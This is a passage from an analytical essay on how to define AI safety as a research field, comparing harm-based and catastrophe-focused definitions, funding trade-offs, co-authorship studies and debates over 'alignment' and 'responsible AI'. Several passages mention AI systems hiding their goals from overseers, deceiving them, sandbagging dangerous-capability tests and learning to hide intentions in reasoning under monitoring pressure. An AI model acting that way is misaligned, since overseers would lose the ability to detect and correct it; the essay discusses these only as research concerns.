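Harding and Kirk-Giannini could answer that research on acceptable risk helps people focus on the harms most worth preventing. British safety regulation partly works this way. Feakins and colleagues explain that it requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", so a company may stop reducing a risk when further efforts would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. But this answer doesn't cover a researcher who recommends accepting more harm from AI for the sake of its benefits. The simplest repair would be to widen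 the definition to include research on how much harm from AI people should accept. The field's common subject would still be harm, but its research wouldn't all have to aim at reducing it.

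## Which definition would do most to reduce harm?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that a definition can only affect harm indirectly. Their practical argument for the harm-based definition relies on the claim that the way people think about a field influences which projects they fund first and which experts governments ask for advice. Suppose research on biased hiring software could prevent a lot of harm, but funders and ministers overlook it because they don't think of it as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would count that as a practical reason to revise the concept.

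### Three imagined communities

To compare the definitions, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three versions of the AI safety research community:

- **The Safe Scenario.** The community ranks projects by how much they can be expected to reduce harm from AI. Governments consult people to the extent that they know how to prevent such harm.
- **The Catastrophic Scenario.** The community ranks projects by how much they can be expected to reduce catastrophic harm from future systems, and governments consult people who know about that.
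- **The Engineering Scenario.** The community ranks projects as in the Safe Scenario but requires them to use engineering methods, and governments consult engineers.

The hiring study and the takeover paper would compete on equal terms in the Safe Scenario. The hiring study would be at a disadvantage in the Catastrophic Scenario, and the takeover paper would be in the Engineering Scenario. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect the Safe Scenario to prevent the most harm, because the other two communities automatically give some useful projects low priority. They also find it plausible that researchers with broader social and technical expertise would have ideas that help with every kind of risk, including catastrophes. The shared remedies for hate speech and bomb-making instructions give this some support.

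The Safe Scenario, though, combines the harm-based definition with a rule for ranking projects. The definition alone only determines which projects belong to the field, so a real community could adopt it and still fund whatever its senior members found most interesting.

### The subset argument

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue informally, but the core of their reasoning is a simple fact about sets. Let *S* be the set of all projects aimed at reducing harm from AI, and let *C* be the projects in *S* that concern future catastrophes. Let *v*(*x*) be the amount of harm that project *x* can be expected to prevent. Every project in *C* is also in *S*, so

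highest *v*(*x*) in *S* ≥ highest *v*(*x*) in *C*.

A funder who can choose from all of *S* can still choose the best project in *C*, and has no reason to choose another unless it is better. The same holds if *x* stands for a whole year's grants, or if *C* contains the projects that use engineering methods. The two sides are equal if the best project concerns catastrophes, because both communities will then fund it. People who worry mainly about catastrophes therefore seem to lose nothing by joining a broader field.

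But the same argument would favour a much broader field than Harding and Kirk-Giannini want. A field that also included AI piano tutors, or all of science, would contain all of *S*, so its best project would be at least as good as the best one in *S*. Nobody would run an AI safety foundation that way, because its staff would spend most of their time on irrelevant grant applications and would judge many of them badly. A field that covers all harms from AI has some of the same problems.

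### What if reviewers make mistakes?

Suppose a foundation can fund one of two projects. A catastrophe project is worth 10, meaning that it can be expected to prevent ten units of harm, and a near-term project is worth 4. Reviewers always rate the near-term project correctly. They rate the catastrophe project 10 with probability 0.4, and otherwise rate it 0, perhaps because it has no results that they know how to check. In a narrow field, the foundation considers only the catastrophe project, so it gets 10. In a broad field, it funds the project with the higher rating and can expect

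0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4.

The narrow field therefore prevents more harm. But if the catastrophe project is worth only 2, and reviewers rate it 2 or 0, the broad field always funds the near-term project and gets 4, while the narrow field gets 2.

More generally, let the catastrophe project be worth *c* and the near-term project *n*, and let *q* be the probability that reviewers rate the catastrophe project correctly. If *c* is greater than *n*, the broad field does worse on average by (1 − *q*)(*c* − *n*). If *c* is smaller, the broad field does better by *n* − *c*. Which definition is better depends on how often reviewers overlook good catastrophe research and how much value is lost when they do.

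The foundation won't know in advance whether *c* is 10 or 2. Suppose that each is equally likely, and that reviewers give 60% of catastrophe projects a 0 whatever they are worth. A foundation that knew this would ignore a 0 and expect the project to be worth 6, the average of 10 and 2, so it would fund that project ahead of the near-term one. It would turn down a catastrophe project only when reviewers rated it 2.

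| Harm prevented if the catastrophe project is worth | Narrow field | Broad field that trusts its ratings | Broad field that corrects its ratings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 10 | 6.4 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 10 or 2, with equal probability | 6 | 5.2 | 6.4 |

So the subset argument works for a foundation that understands its reviewers' mistakes, but a foundation that trusts its ratings would do better in the narrow field whenever the chance that the catastrophe project is worth 10 exceeds about 36%. Real foundations would find it hard to correct for these mistakes. A hospital can count the tumours that its radiologists missed, but a funder who rejected a good paper on AI takeover may never learn that it was good.

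Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that technical work on existing systems is much easier to do and to assess. They use this to argue against the Catastrophic Scenario, and it partly supports their argument, since researchers who can test their ideas learn sooner which ones are wrong. But this difference also makes the mistake in the example more likely. Reviewers should rate a project lower if it will probably fail, but not just because its success would be hard to demonstrate.

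Reviewers could also overrate catastrophe research, for instance by multiplying billions of lives by a probability that is little more than a guess. In the example, the broad field would then fund a bad catastrophe project, but the narrow field would have funded it anyway.

### Does the argument assume its conclusion?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini judge definitions by how well they help to reduce harm from AI, and favour defining AI safety as research aimed at reducing that harm. A critic could say that this result was inevitable. If the goal were to reduce catastrophic harm, similar reasoning would favour the catastrophic-risk definition, because a community that ranked projects by how much catastrophic harm they prevented should be best at preventing catastrophes.

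This is a fair criticism of the three scenarios. Harding and Kirk-Giannini stipulate that the Safe community ranks projects by their expected contribution to reducing harm, so it is unsurprising that this community reduces harm effectively. The criticism is weaker against the purpose itself, because people who worry about extinction also want less harm from AI. Someone who thinks catastrophes account for most of the expected harm can accept the purpose and still defend a narrow field, as the funding example shows.

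People sometimes achieve a goal better by aiming at something more specific. A government that wants a healthy economy may give its central bank an inflation target instead of telling it to do whatever is best. Similarly, a field could reduce harm most by concentrating on one kind of harm. Whether this is true of AI safety is an empirical question, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini's choice of purpose doesn't settle it.

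### Would catastrophe research lose out?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider the worry that catastrophe research would get less priority in the Safe Scenario. They reply that it would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it reduces harm more than other work does. They suspect that it doesn't, in which case the Catastrophic Scenario is the less safe one.

This reply assumes that reviewers will recognise good catastrophe research, but some might not consider it seriously. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public debate treats extreme risks, criticises a *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A reviewer who agreed with the editorial might give the takeover paper a 0 without asking how likely a takeover was or how bad it would be. A reviewer who thought only extinction mattered might dismiss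 the hiring study in the same way.

Much of the public debate is about the opposite worry, that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in total in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. They then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, or how likely and how serious those outcomes would be.

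In the first and third experiments, the headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines had no consistent effect on concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests. The larger third experiment found no such drop.

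*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post, cites this study and argues that people should generally assume claims about distraction are false. That may be right about worries, since someone can start to worry about extinction without worrying less about bias. But a foundation that gives £100,000 to the hiring team can't give the same £100,000 to the philosopher. Hoes and Gilardi measured people's concerns, not how funders divide their money.

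### What happened in other fields?

Snakebite shows how a category can affect funding. The World Health Organization (WHO) added it in 2009 to its list of neglected tropical diseases, which are mostly infections. According to *Perspective on the Therapeutics of Anti-Snake Venom*, the WHO later quietly moved it to a list of "other forgotten conditions" that its plans to eradicate these diseases didn't cover. The WHO restored snakebite to the main list in June 2017. *Snakebite envenomation turns again into a neglected tropical disease!* (Chippaux, 2017) predicted that this would give researchers access to new funding.

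Funding for snakebite research then grew every year from 2018 to 2021. *Landscape of toxin-neutralizing therapeutics for snakebite envenoming (2015–2022)* reports that those four years brought in more money than all of 2007 to 2017. The new listing probably helped, but it was part of a wider campaign that also led to a World Health Assembly resolution in 2018 and a WHO roadmap in 2019. Snakebite had also been on the list from 2009 until 2013, when funding was lower, so being listed was evidently not enough by itself to raise funding to the later level.

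Funding for many of the other listed diseases fell or leveled off. Some of their money might have gone to snakebite, or they might have lost it anyway.

In autism research, for example, a broader definition may have drawn attention away from severe cases. An early official definition required gross deficits in language, while later ones include people with much milder difficulties. *State of the Field* says that early studies found intellectual disability in as many as 70% of autistic people and that some recent ones found it in as few as 30% of autistic children, though their methods may have led to an underestimate. It also says that studies increasingly underrepresent autistic people who have an intellectual disability or speak very little.

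Autistic people with intellectual impairment were once much more prominent in research. *Are Children Severely Affected by Autism Spectrum Disorder Underrepresented in Treatment Studies?* describes an earlier survey of ten years of papers in one autism journal. Of the papers that gave information about participants' IQ, 74% focused on people with some intellectual impairment.

The broader definition may not be the main cause of this change. People who can answer a questionnaire or lie still in a brain scanner are easier to study, so researchers might have favoured them under any definition that included them. A smaller share of the research can also be a larger amount, if the field has grown enough. Still, the case suggests that if AI safety were defined more broadly, research on takeover could get a smaller share of the field's work because it is harder to do. The hiring team could gain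 funding by joining the field, as snakebite researchers did when the WHO added snakebite to its list.

### Gatekeepers and advisers

In the Catastrophic Scenario, a team that studies today's chatbots has to argue that its results will apply to future systems. It might claim that a way of supervising models that only write text will also work on other kinds of model, or that its findings about transformers, the design behind today's language models, will hold for later designs. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that such claims vary in plausibility. They object that the people who make them will mostly be those who already accept the catastrophic-risk definition, so the field would reject other researchers whose experiments were just as useful.

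Some safety researchers have tried to make this step explicit. A comment on Scholl's forum post *Safetywashing* (2022) describes X-Risk Sheets, a questionnaire for researchers to include in any paper they claim reduces existential risk from AI. This is still a form of gatekeeping, but outsiders can at least see what the gatekeepers ask, and reviewers can criticise the answers. Researchers would also have to explain their aims under the harm-based definition, but a team that had found a fault in a medical program could do so in a sentence.

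Governments often choose advisers less formally. During the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, interviewed the businessman Elon Musk about AI. AlgoSoc's opinion piece *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) argued that this should alarm safety engineers because Musk's safety record was very poor. In the Safe Scenario, governments would choose advisers for their knowledge of how to prevent harm. But real governments would first have to decide who had that knowledge, which is part of what the research communities disagree about.

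Khlaaf and Myers West raise a different concern about experts, drawing on Starr's view that technical experts in a democracy should estimate risks and leave society to decide which to accept. On this view, adding specialists in bias and privacy to an advisory board could improve its estimates, but it wouldn't entitle the board to decide how much harm the public should tolerate.

### Can companies misuse either definition?

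Harding and Kirk-Giannini also warn that the catastrophic-risk definition could help companies talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. They cite *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), which draws on documents obtained through freedom of information requests. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was publicly calling for AI regulation, but the documents showed that the company had lobbied in 2022 to weaken the European Union's AI Act. It had argued that officials shouldn't classify general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as "high risk", a label that would have brought strict requirements for transparency and human oversight. The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 didn't classify them that way.

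This shows that a company can call for regulation and lobby against parts of it, but we can learn little about definitions from it. The safety measures that OpenAI described to officials included a ban on generating images of specific individuals, notices that users were dealing with an AI, and work on tools to detect AI-generated images, all of which address present harms. When it argued for lighter rules, OpenAI was using a concept of safety closer to the harm-based definition than to the catastrophic-risk one.

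*Beware safety-washing*, a 2023 post on an effective altruism forum, warns that a company might use a broad concept this way, talking about "safety" when it only means that its AI is unbiased and not hateful. One commenter objected that such work is relevant to safety, and feared that people would use the charge of safety-washing as a "bludgeon" against anyone who disagreed with them about the best approach. Under either definition, critics could accuse a company of safety-washing for doing work that its researchers sincerely considered important.

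Khlaaf and Myers West come closer to supporting Harding and Kirk-Giannini's warning. They accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of using existential risk and a supposed arms race with China to justify rapid military adoption of AI, at lower safety standards than defence systems normally have to meet. But they want to restore the engineers' standards, and a broader definition of the field wouldn't do that by itself.

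A broad definition can also make safetywashing easier, as Fearnley and Habli warn. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) studied how closely scores on safety tests follow general ability. They combined each model's results on 12 ability tests into a capability score, then calculated the rank correlation between this score and its score on each safety test across models. A correlation of 1 would mean that both scores ranked the models in the same order.

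Among chat models, scores on MT-Bench, a conversation test that researchers had used to measure alignment with human preferences, had a correlation of 0.79 with general ability. The ability tests correlated with one another at only 0.68 on average, so MT-Bench was hardly distinct from a test of ability. A company could probably raise its MT-Bench score by training a larger model and then advertise the result as a safety advance.

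Ren and colleagues define AI safety research by goals that researchers can empirically distinguish from general improvements in capability. This could exclude work that prevents real harm. If larger models recommended fewer dangerous drug doses, for example, reducing such mistakes might not count as a separate goal. Funders could reasonably leave this work to companies that would do it anyway, but patients would still benefit from it.

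### Should ethics and safety teams merge?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend that researchers present work on social and catastrophic harms at the same conferences and publish it in the same places. They want people who study toxic language to follow research on the internal workings of models, and people who study deception by AI to learn from research on misinformation. They also say AI companies shouldn't have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

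Their scenarios may make separation look worse than it is, because each contains only one research community. In practice, a narrow AI safety community exists alongside an AI ethics community with its own conferences, so it would be better to compare one broad community with two specialised ones. If another funder pays for the hiring study, it matters much less that AI safety funders ignore it.

Specialists may also be better at judging research in their own area. In the funding example, suppose the broad foundation sent the project worth 10 to specialists who recognised its value 90% of the time. It could then expect a value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4, almost as much as the narrow field. A broad funder therefore has good reason to use specialised reviewers, or to set aside some money for research that is hard to assess.

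Fearnley and Habli suggest that some division between fields could help people assign responsibilities, adapt their methods and organise research. A company can get many of the benefits of integration without merging its teams, for instance if they share tools and test results. A merged team would have one head and one budget, and if its head cared only about catastrophes, there might be nobody left to argue for work on bias. But separate teams could build the same filter twice, or each assume that the other was dealing with a problem.

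The British government gave its AI Safety Institute a broad remit and later narrowed it. When the government set up the institute in 2023, Sunak said that it would explore risks ranging from bias and misinformation to "the most extreme risks of all", according to The Independent. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", and an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned".

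In *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle told the chair of a parliamentary committee that others were dealing with bias and freedom of speech. If their work was effective, the institute could specialise without leaving harms in those areas unaddressed. Kyle also insisted that the institute's work "won't change", which makes it hard to tell how much it had worked on bias under the broader remit.

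## Is one broad concept better than several narrow ones?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini hope that a broad concept of AI safety will bring safety and ethics researchers together. Other researchers disagree about whether the two groups should unite and whether one term should cover such different aims.

### How separate are safety and ethics researchers?

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured the gap using 102,329 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at 12 conferences. Nine of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing in general, and three specialise in AI ethics or in secure and trustworthy AI. The researchers searched the papers for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "gender bias". In a trial on 225 papers, the keywords matched 91% of the safety papers and 80%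 of the ethics papers, but also many irrelevant papers. The researchers therefore used a language model to keep only the matches mainly about safety or ethics, which left 6,442 papers.

They then classed each paper by its keywords. A paper that matched *s* safety keywords and *e* ethics keywords scored *s*/(*s* + *e*), so 1 meant pure safety, 0 meant pure ethics and anything in between was mixed. This gave 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. Some keywords are very general. The safety list includes "testing" and "validation", so an audit of hiring software that mentioned "gender bias" and "testing" would count as mixed.

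Roytburg and Miller scored authors in the same way, based on their papers. They linked any two authors who had written a paper together, and kept the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. Of the links, 83.1% joined authors from the same side. If people had chosen their co-authors without regard to field, about half would have.

Roytburg and Miller describe these links as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". That can't be right, because 51% of the authors had mixed scores. Their other figures suggest what happened. Among links involving a safety author, 73.5% were to another safety author, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2%. For every link between the two sides, there were therefore 0.735/0.265 ≈ 2.8 links within safety and 0.682/0.318 ≈ 2.1 within ethics. The share of links that crossed the divide was

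1 / (1 + 2.8 + 2.1) ≈ 17%.

The other 83% were within safety or ethics. Since this leaves no separate group for mixed authors, Roytburg and Miller must have assigned each mixed author to one side. So their result is that people who lean towards safety mostly write with others who lean the same way, and likewise for ethics.

The method also produces some of this separation by itself. Authors get their labels from the same papers that link them, so two people who write all their papers together will always get the same label. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels at random, but that doesn't correct for this effect.

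They also counted the steps between authors, where a co-author is one step away and a co-author's co-author is two. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels. But only 15.0% of ethics–ethics pairs were connected, so an ethics researcher was slightly less likely to be connected to another ethics researcher than to a safety researcher. Ethics research may consist of many small groups that have little contact with anyone else.

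Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between safety and ethics depends on a few people. The 1% of authors with the most co-authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the two fields, and the top 5% lay on 88%. But the figures were nearly as high, at 53% and 86%, when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled. People with hundreds of co-authors lie on many of the shortest paths between any two groups, so most of this concentration is not specific to safety and ethics.

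They make three proposals for uniting the fields:

- **Shared benchmarks.** A single test could require a model to resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safeguards) and also to treat groups fairly.
- **Shared venues.** Conferences could hold joint tracks and doctoral workshops that require technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both fields.
- **Combined methods.** Auditors could use interpretability to look for bias inside a model, and safety researchers could use methods from ethics for involving the public when they decide which human values a system should follow.

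These all seem worth trying, but people can do them without agreeing on a name. A benchmark can test for jailbreaks and unfairness together whether or not anyone calls unfairness a safety problem.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh make the more limited recommendation that researchers work on problems the two fields share. They leave open whether the communities or their moral outlooks should merge, since separate groups can explore different ideas without a forced compromise. They had a language model rate 3,536 papers on how far each engaged with the other field and combined the concerns of both fields. It gave 95.4% low ratings on both measures. They call this "disengagement" and describe it as a deliberate refusal, but a paper on how a model adds numbers would get the same ratings if its authors had no reason to mention ethics.

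Only 59 papers scored highly on both. About 31% of these dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged papers. None dealt with making systems robust against attack, compared with 20% of the disengaged papers. The two fields overlap mostly on the question of whose values an AI system should follow, which both call "alignment".

### Three things people mean by "alignment"

In *Position* (2026), Jha, Svarc and Bagiński argue that "alignment" covers competing aims. They say that anyone who wants to align AI has to answer what we are aligning and what we are aligning it to, and they find three common pairs of answers.

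| Concept | What people want to align | What they want to align it to | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Task reliability** | The measurable behaviour of a system | Its developers' intentions | A chatbot invents a source |
| **Social judiciousness** | Systems in use, in their social setting | A moral or social standard | A video site maximises clicks, as its designers intended, and polarises its users |
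| **Takeover avoidance** | The goals of future, highly capable systems | Goals that don't lead to a takeover | A system hides its goals until nobody can stop it |

A hiring program that discriminated exactly as a prejudiced employer wanted would be perfectly aligned in the first sense and badly misaligned in the second. It would be irrelevant to the third.

Jha and colleagues argue that these concepts can conflict because the people who use them worry about different sources of harm. Some harm comes from incompetence, as when a police force relies on a program that has learned crude associations from biased records. Other harm comes from systems that pursue a bad goal competently. People who worry about takeover are always worried about competent systems, so they may object to changes that make a system better at its job.

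Suppose a developer trains a medical chatbot to make fewer false statements. The training improves task reliability, and it improves social judiciousness because the chatbot misleads fewer patients. But if the training gave the model a more accurate picture of the world, the model might also understand its own situation better. It could then be better at deceiving its overseers, or at deliberately doing badly on a test for dangerous abilities. Someone who worries about takeover might therefore oppose the training unless the developer added other safeguards.

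This conflict is possible, but nobody has shown that it happens. Jha and colleagues list it as a question for future experiments. Whether it happens also depends on how the developer reduces false statements. A chatbot that has learned to say "I don't know" more often will mislead fewer patients without knowing anything new. People who worry about takeover also have their own reasons to want models that make fewer false statements, especially about what the models are doing.

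A better example for Jha and colleagues comes from work on reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. A developer might penalise a model whenever this reasoning looks offensive or suspicious. This would spare users some troubling text, but OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that such training can teach a model to hide its intentions, which would make a takeover harder to detect.

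The concepts also differ in whether they describe what a system should do or what it should avoid. Let *D*(*a*) mean that the system does *a*, and *W*(*a*) that its developers want it to do *a*. One could ask for either of these:

- *W*(*a*) → *D*(*a*) for every *a*: the system does everything they want;
- *D*(*a*) → *W*(*a*) for every *a*: the system does nothing they don't want.

A system that is switched off meets the second condition but not the first. Jha and colleagues express both ideas with the second formula and say that they differ in what people check. It is much easier to check whether a model solves a set of maths problems than whether it avoids every possible kind of bad behaviour. They point out that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini made false statements more often than its earlier GPT-4.5 on one test, so a company can get more of what it wants from a model and also more of what it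 wants to avoid.

### Should researchers keep the aims apart?

Jha and colleagues make five recommendations:

1. Researchers should separate policy goals from scientific ones. "Prevent people from gradually losing power to AI" is a policy goal, and researchers who share it might still disagree about whether a chatbot should contradict its users. A chatbot that does so could protect them from delusions, but it would also give its developer more influence over what they believe.
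2. They should be open about differences in method. Work on takeover has to speculate about future systems, but predictions about how today's systems will affect society are speculative too.
3. They should say what they are aligning and to what, and conferences should have separate tracks and reviewers for different kinds of alignment.
4. They should use more specific terms. Someone who studies the apparent preferences of today's models could call the subject "preference alignment", so that critics can question the experiment without having to argue about takeover.
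5. They should explain these differences to policymakers. The EU's AI Act mentions alignment with human intent, but auditing a model for demographic bias requires very different methods from testing whether it can copy itself.

The recommendation to use separate reviewers conflicts with Roytburg and Miller's plan for mixed panels. Jha and colleagues cite Roytburg and Miller's study in support of this recommendation, on the grounds that the two communities have different expertise. They describe the study as an analysis of citations, but it measured co-authorship, so it doesn't show whether the two groups read each other's work. A paper on jailbreaks probably needs a reviewer who knows about jailbreaks, but if the paper's defence works by refusing anything written in a dialect, a specialist in bias is more likely to notice. Conferences could use specialists for most reviews and add someone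 from the other field when a method might affect both.

One objection is that the different aims of alignment rarely conflict in practice. Jha and colleagues agree that some work, such as filtering training data, serves several aims, but reply that even outside evaluations, which sound good for everyone, can go wrong if an official who cares about bias ends up paying for a test of self-replication. They haven't found a published argument that the aims are broadly compatible, and they think anyone who claims this should provide one.

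The example of the official shows that an ambiguous word can waste money, which is a good reason to be specific, but it doesn't show that the aims conflict. The claims that the aims are "mostly compatible" and "often in conflict" are both guesses until someone measures how each of a sample of real interventions affects bias, reliability and the abilities a system would need for a takeover.

Jha and colleagues also call Roytburg and Miller's plans for unifying the fields "premature", because a map of who writes with whom can't show whether their goals are compatible. That is true, but working together could help researchers find out. A joint team would be well placed to run the experiment on false statements, which requires expertise in both measuring misinformation and testing for scheming.

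### Do conflicting aims count against a broad concept?

Jha and colleagues compare the three kinds of alignment to being red all over and being green all over, two properties that nothing can have at once. They argue that if an intervention helps with one aim and sets back another, no single ideal can unite the two aims.

Medicine often has conflicts like this. A family doctor who prescribes an antibiotic may cure a child's ear infection a day or two sooner, but every prescription gives bacteria a chance to become resistant, which can harm later patients. Family doctors and public health specialists both work in medicine despite this conflict. Having them in the same field is useful because deciding when the child's benefit justifies the prescription takes knowledge of both the treatment and the resistance it may cause.

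The same is true of AI safety as a field. Under the harm-based definition, researchers who reduce a chatbot's false statements and researchers who worry that this will help it scheme are both trying to prevent harm from AI, but they disagree about which choice prevents more. The broad concept at least makes the trade-off part of AI safety researchers' work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want researchers to study how safeguards from the two fields affect one another, and they cite a proof that it is harder to build a learning system that is both robust and private than one that is only robust or only private. A researcher who thought privacy belonged to another field might never look for such a result.

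The comparison with medicine is limited because doctors can count infections and deaths, while estimates of the probability of AI takeover may differ by a factor of a thousand. The broad concept requires people to compare the harms but doesn't provide a way to do it.

Ambiguity does more damage in a word that describes a system than in the name of a field. Calling a project "AI safety research" only tells people roughly what it is for, but someone who hears that a model is "aligned" may decide to use it. If the speaker means that the model follows instructions and the listener takes it to mean that the model won't discriminate, people could get hurt. Jha and colleagues' argument is therefore much stronger against calling a model "aligned" than against using a broad name for a field.

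### Separating safety from security

*AI Safety vs. AI Security*, by Lin, Sun and Shroff, proposes dividing the subject by whether anyone intends the harm, and explains why with an example from communications. Suppose Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line. She can attach a checksum, a short number calculated from the message by a public rule. Bob repeats the calculation, and if he gets a different number, noise has probably changed the message. But a checksum is useless against Eve, who can alter the message on purpose and calculate a new checksum to match. To let Bob detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key she shares with him.

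Noise and Eve can do the same damage, but Alice needs different tools to deal with each. Lin, Sun and Shroff think a clear distinction between safety and security would help funders divide their money and help regulators write suitable rules, such as testing before release for safety and cybersecurity standards for security.

The distinction describes most engineering accurately, but it fits AI safety research less well. Silva and Oduro found that 21% of safety papers design attacks on models, and many of these papers would have to move to the new field. Takeover is also hard to classify. Lin, Sun and Shroff count it as a safety risk, presumably because nobody intends it. But a system that hid its goals from its overseers would be much more like Eve than like noise, and the overseers would need methods that work against an opponent.

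The distinction between safety and security is useful when choosing tools, but some problems involve both. An attacker who takes over a self-driving car can crash it, and an emergency shutdown offers no protection if an attacker can disable it. Lin, Sun and Shroff recognise this and want companies to manage both kinds of risk together.

In practice, inspectors can usually tell a hacked car from a faulty one, but misuse is harder to classify. If a chatbot writes a computer virus on request, the user meant harm, but the chatbot also failed to refuse an obviously harmful request. Lin, Sun and Shroff place much misuse where safety and security overlap. Their distinction between the two therefore seems more useful for dividing one broad field than for separating two fields.

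### "Responsible AI"

The computer scientist Andrew Ng, who wrote *The Difference Between AI Safety and Responsible AI*, thinks the word "safety" wrongly suggests that the danger lies in AI itself rather than in how people use it. He finds the idea of "laptop safety" obviously flawed, because whether a laptop is safe depends on what someone does with it, and he thinks the same is true of AI. He says aeroplanes are different because a badly built one is likely to crash even with a skilled and attentive pilot.

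His comparison works for deepfake pornography, where the main problem is how people use the technology. It is much less convincing for a chatbot that invents a drug dose when a careful nurse asks a sensible question. That chatbot is more like the badly built aeroplane. Even laptops can be unsafe in themselves if their batteries catch fire.

"Responsible AI" describes the hiring study well but fits the takeover paper poorly, since that paper is about what a system might do against the wishes of the people responsible for it. Whether the new name would be useful depends on the goal. Ng hopes it will speed up AI's benefits and get people to spend less time on what he calls "science-fiction AI fears". Someone who shares those fears would see that as a reason to keep the old name.

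The name "responsible AI" also has a practical problem, because other people already use it. In *Responsible AI is dying. Long live responsible AI* (2025), Causey treats Responsible AI "with a capital R" as an existing field that is in trouble. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use the phrase for all efforts to make AI safe, ethical and beneficial, including AI safety. A funder that renamed an AI safety programme "responsible AI" would have to explain which of these it meant.

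### "Alignment" as a name for the field

In *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute prefers the term "alignment" to "safety". His goal is for AI to bring about very good long-term outcomes, and avoiding disaster is only part of that. He also finds that people mistake "safety" for a demand never to take risks, or think that researchers could succeed by building a safe but useless AGI. But he said in 2022 that the meaning of "alignment" was already slipping and that he might soon need another word.

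In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, the AI researcher David Krueger calls "alignment" a dangerous word. He says that people first used it for the problem of getting an AI system to want what its users want. Then GPT-3 was released, a language model that could do many tasks but didn't follow instructions. To translate "apple" into French, a user might have to type a list of other fruits with their French names and let the model continue it. Developers used alignment techniques to make such models follow instructions, and "alignment" came to mean getting a model to do what people want. But a model can also fail to do what people want because it doesn't know how, which has nothing to do with what it wants.

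Krueger lists several other confusions. People say a model "is aligned" when they mean it seems aligned to them, and they treat alignment as all or nothing even though no model is perfectly aligned. They also confuse a tool that follows instructions with an agent whose values are good enough that people could hand it control. He observes that all these mistakes make the situation look better than it is.

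"Alignment" is an inaccurate name for the whole field because an aligned system can still do enormous harm. An AI system that did exactly what a terrorist wanted would be aligned with the terrorist. Krueger worries about systems that serve companies that care only about profit. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites research on how individually safe AI systems could weaken social institutions when many people use them. A field that studied only alignment would leave out theft, misuse and much of AI policy.

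A broad concept is also hard to apply. *"AI Alignment" is a Dangerously Overloaded Term*, a forum post, proposes splitting alignment into "aimability" (whether people can point an AI system at a chosen goal) and "goalcraft" (choosing a good goal). The post reports Twitter polls in which people were about evenly divided over whether "alignment" included both. The sample wasn't representative, but a term that even interested people interpret so differently would be a poor basis for a funding rule. The two new terms are much clearer. For example, an AI system that obeys a terrorist is a success at aimability but a failure at goalcraft.

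### Should people drop a confusing word?

Most words have several related meanings and cause no trouble. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) examines cases in which the ambiguity benefits the speaker, a practice it calls "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslighting". For example, a company says its model is aligned, and the public imagines a machine that shares human values. When a critic objects, the company explains that it only meant the model had done well in a certain kind of training. LaCroix and colleagues say this can happen without any intention to deceive, because people can easily foresee how the public will understand the word.

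Glosslighting differs from the change of subject that worried Strawson because, as LaCroix and colleagues point out, the speaker benefits from the old and new meanings at the same time.

They recommend avoiding technical terms that are likely to seriously mislead the public. They quote the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who in the 1970s criticised programmers for giving parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND. He suggested a meaningless name like G0034 instead, so that the programmer would have to convince people that the program understood anything.

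McDermott's advice works well for a piece of code, but strangers need to be able to tell from a field's name what it is about. If AI safety were called "Field 34", nobody could mistake the name for a promise that AI was safe, but students, donors and ministers wouldn't know why they should care about the field. The words "AI safety" convey the main point, that the research is about preventing harm. They are more misleading as praise for a product than as the name of a field. Instead of calling its model safe or aligned, a company can avoid confusion by reporting, for example, that the model refused 97% of requests for help with weapons. Readers can then ask which requests the company tried.

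## How can definitions be compared when a field's goals are diffuse?

The criteria of descriptive accuracy, normative usefulness and fit with practice are easiest to apply when everyone wants the same thing from a concept. The zoologists who redefined "fish", for example, wanted to state general truths about animals. People who work on AI safety want different things from the concept of AI safety, so a definition that helps some of them can hinder others.

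### What people disagree about

People in the field do not all have the same goals. One researcher mainly wants humanity to survive, and another mainly wants AI systems to treat poor people fairly. They could agree about every fact and still want to fund different projects.

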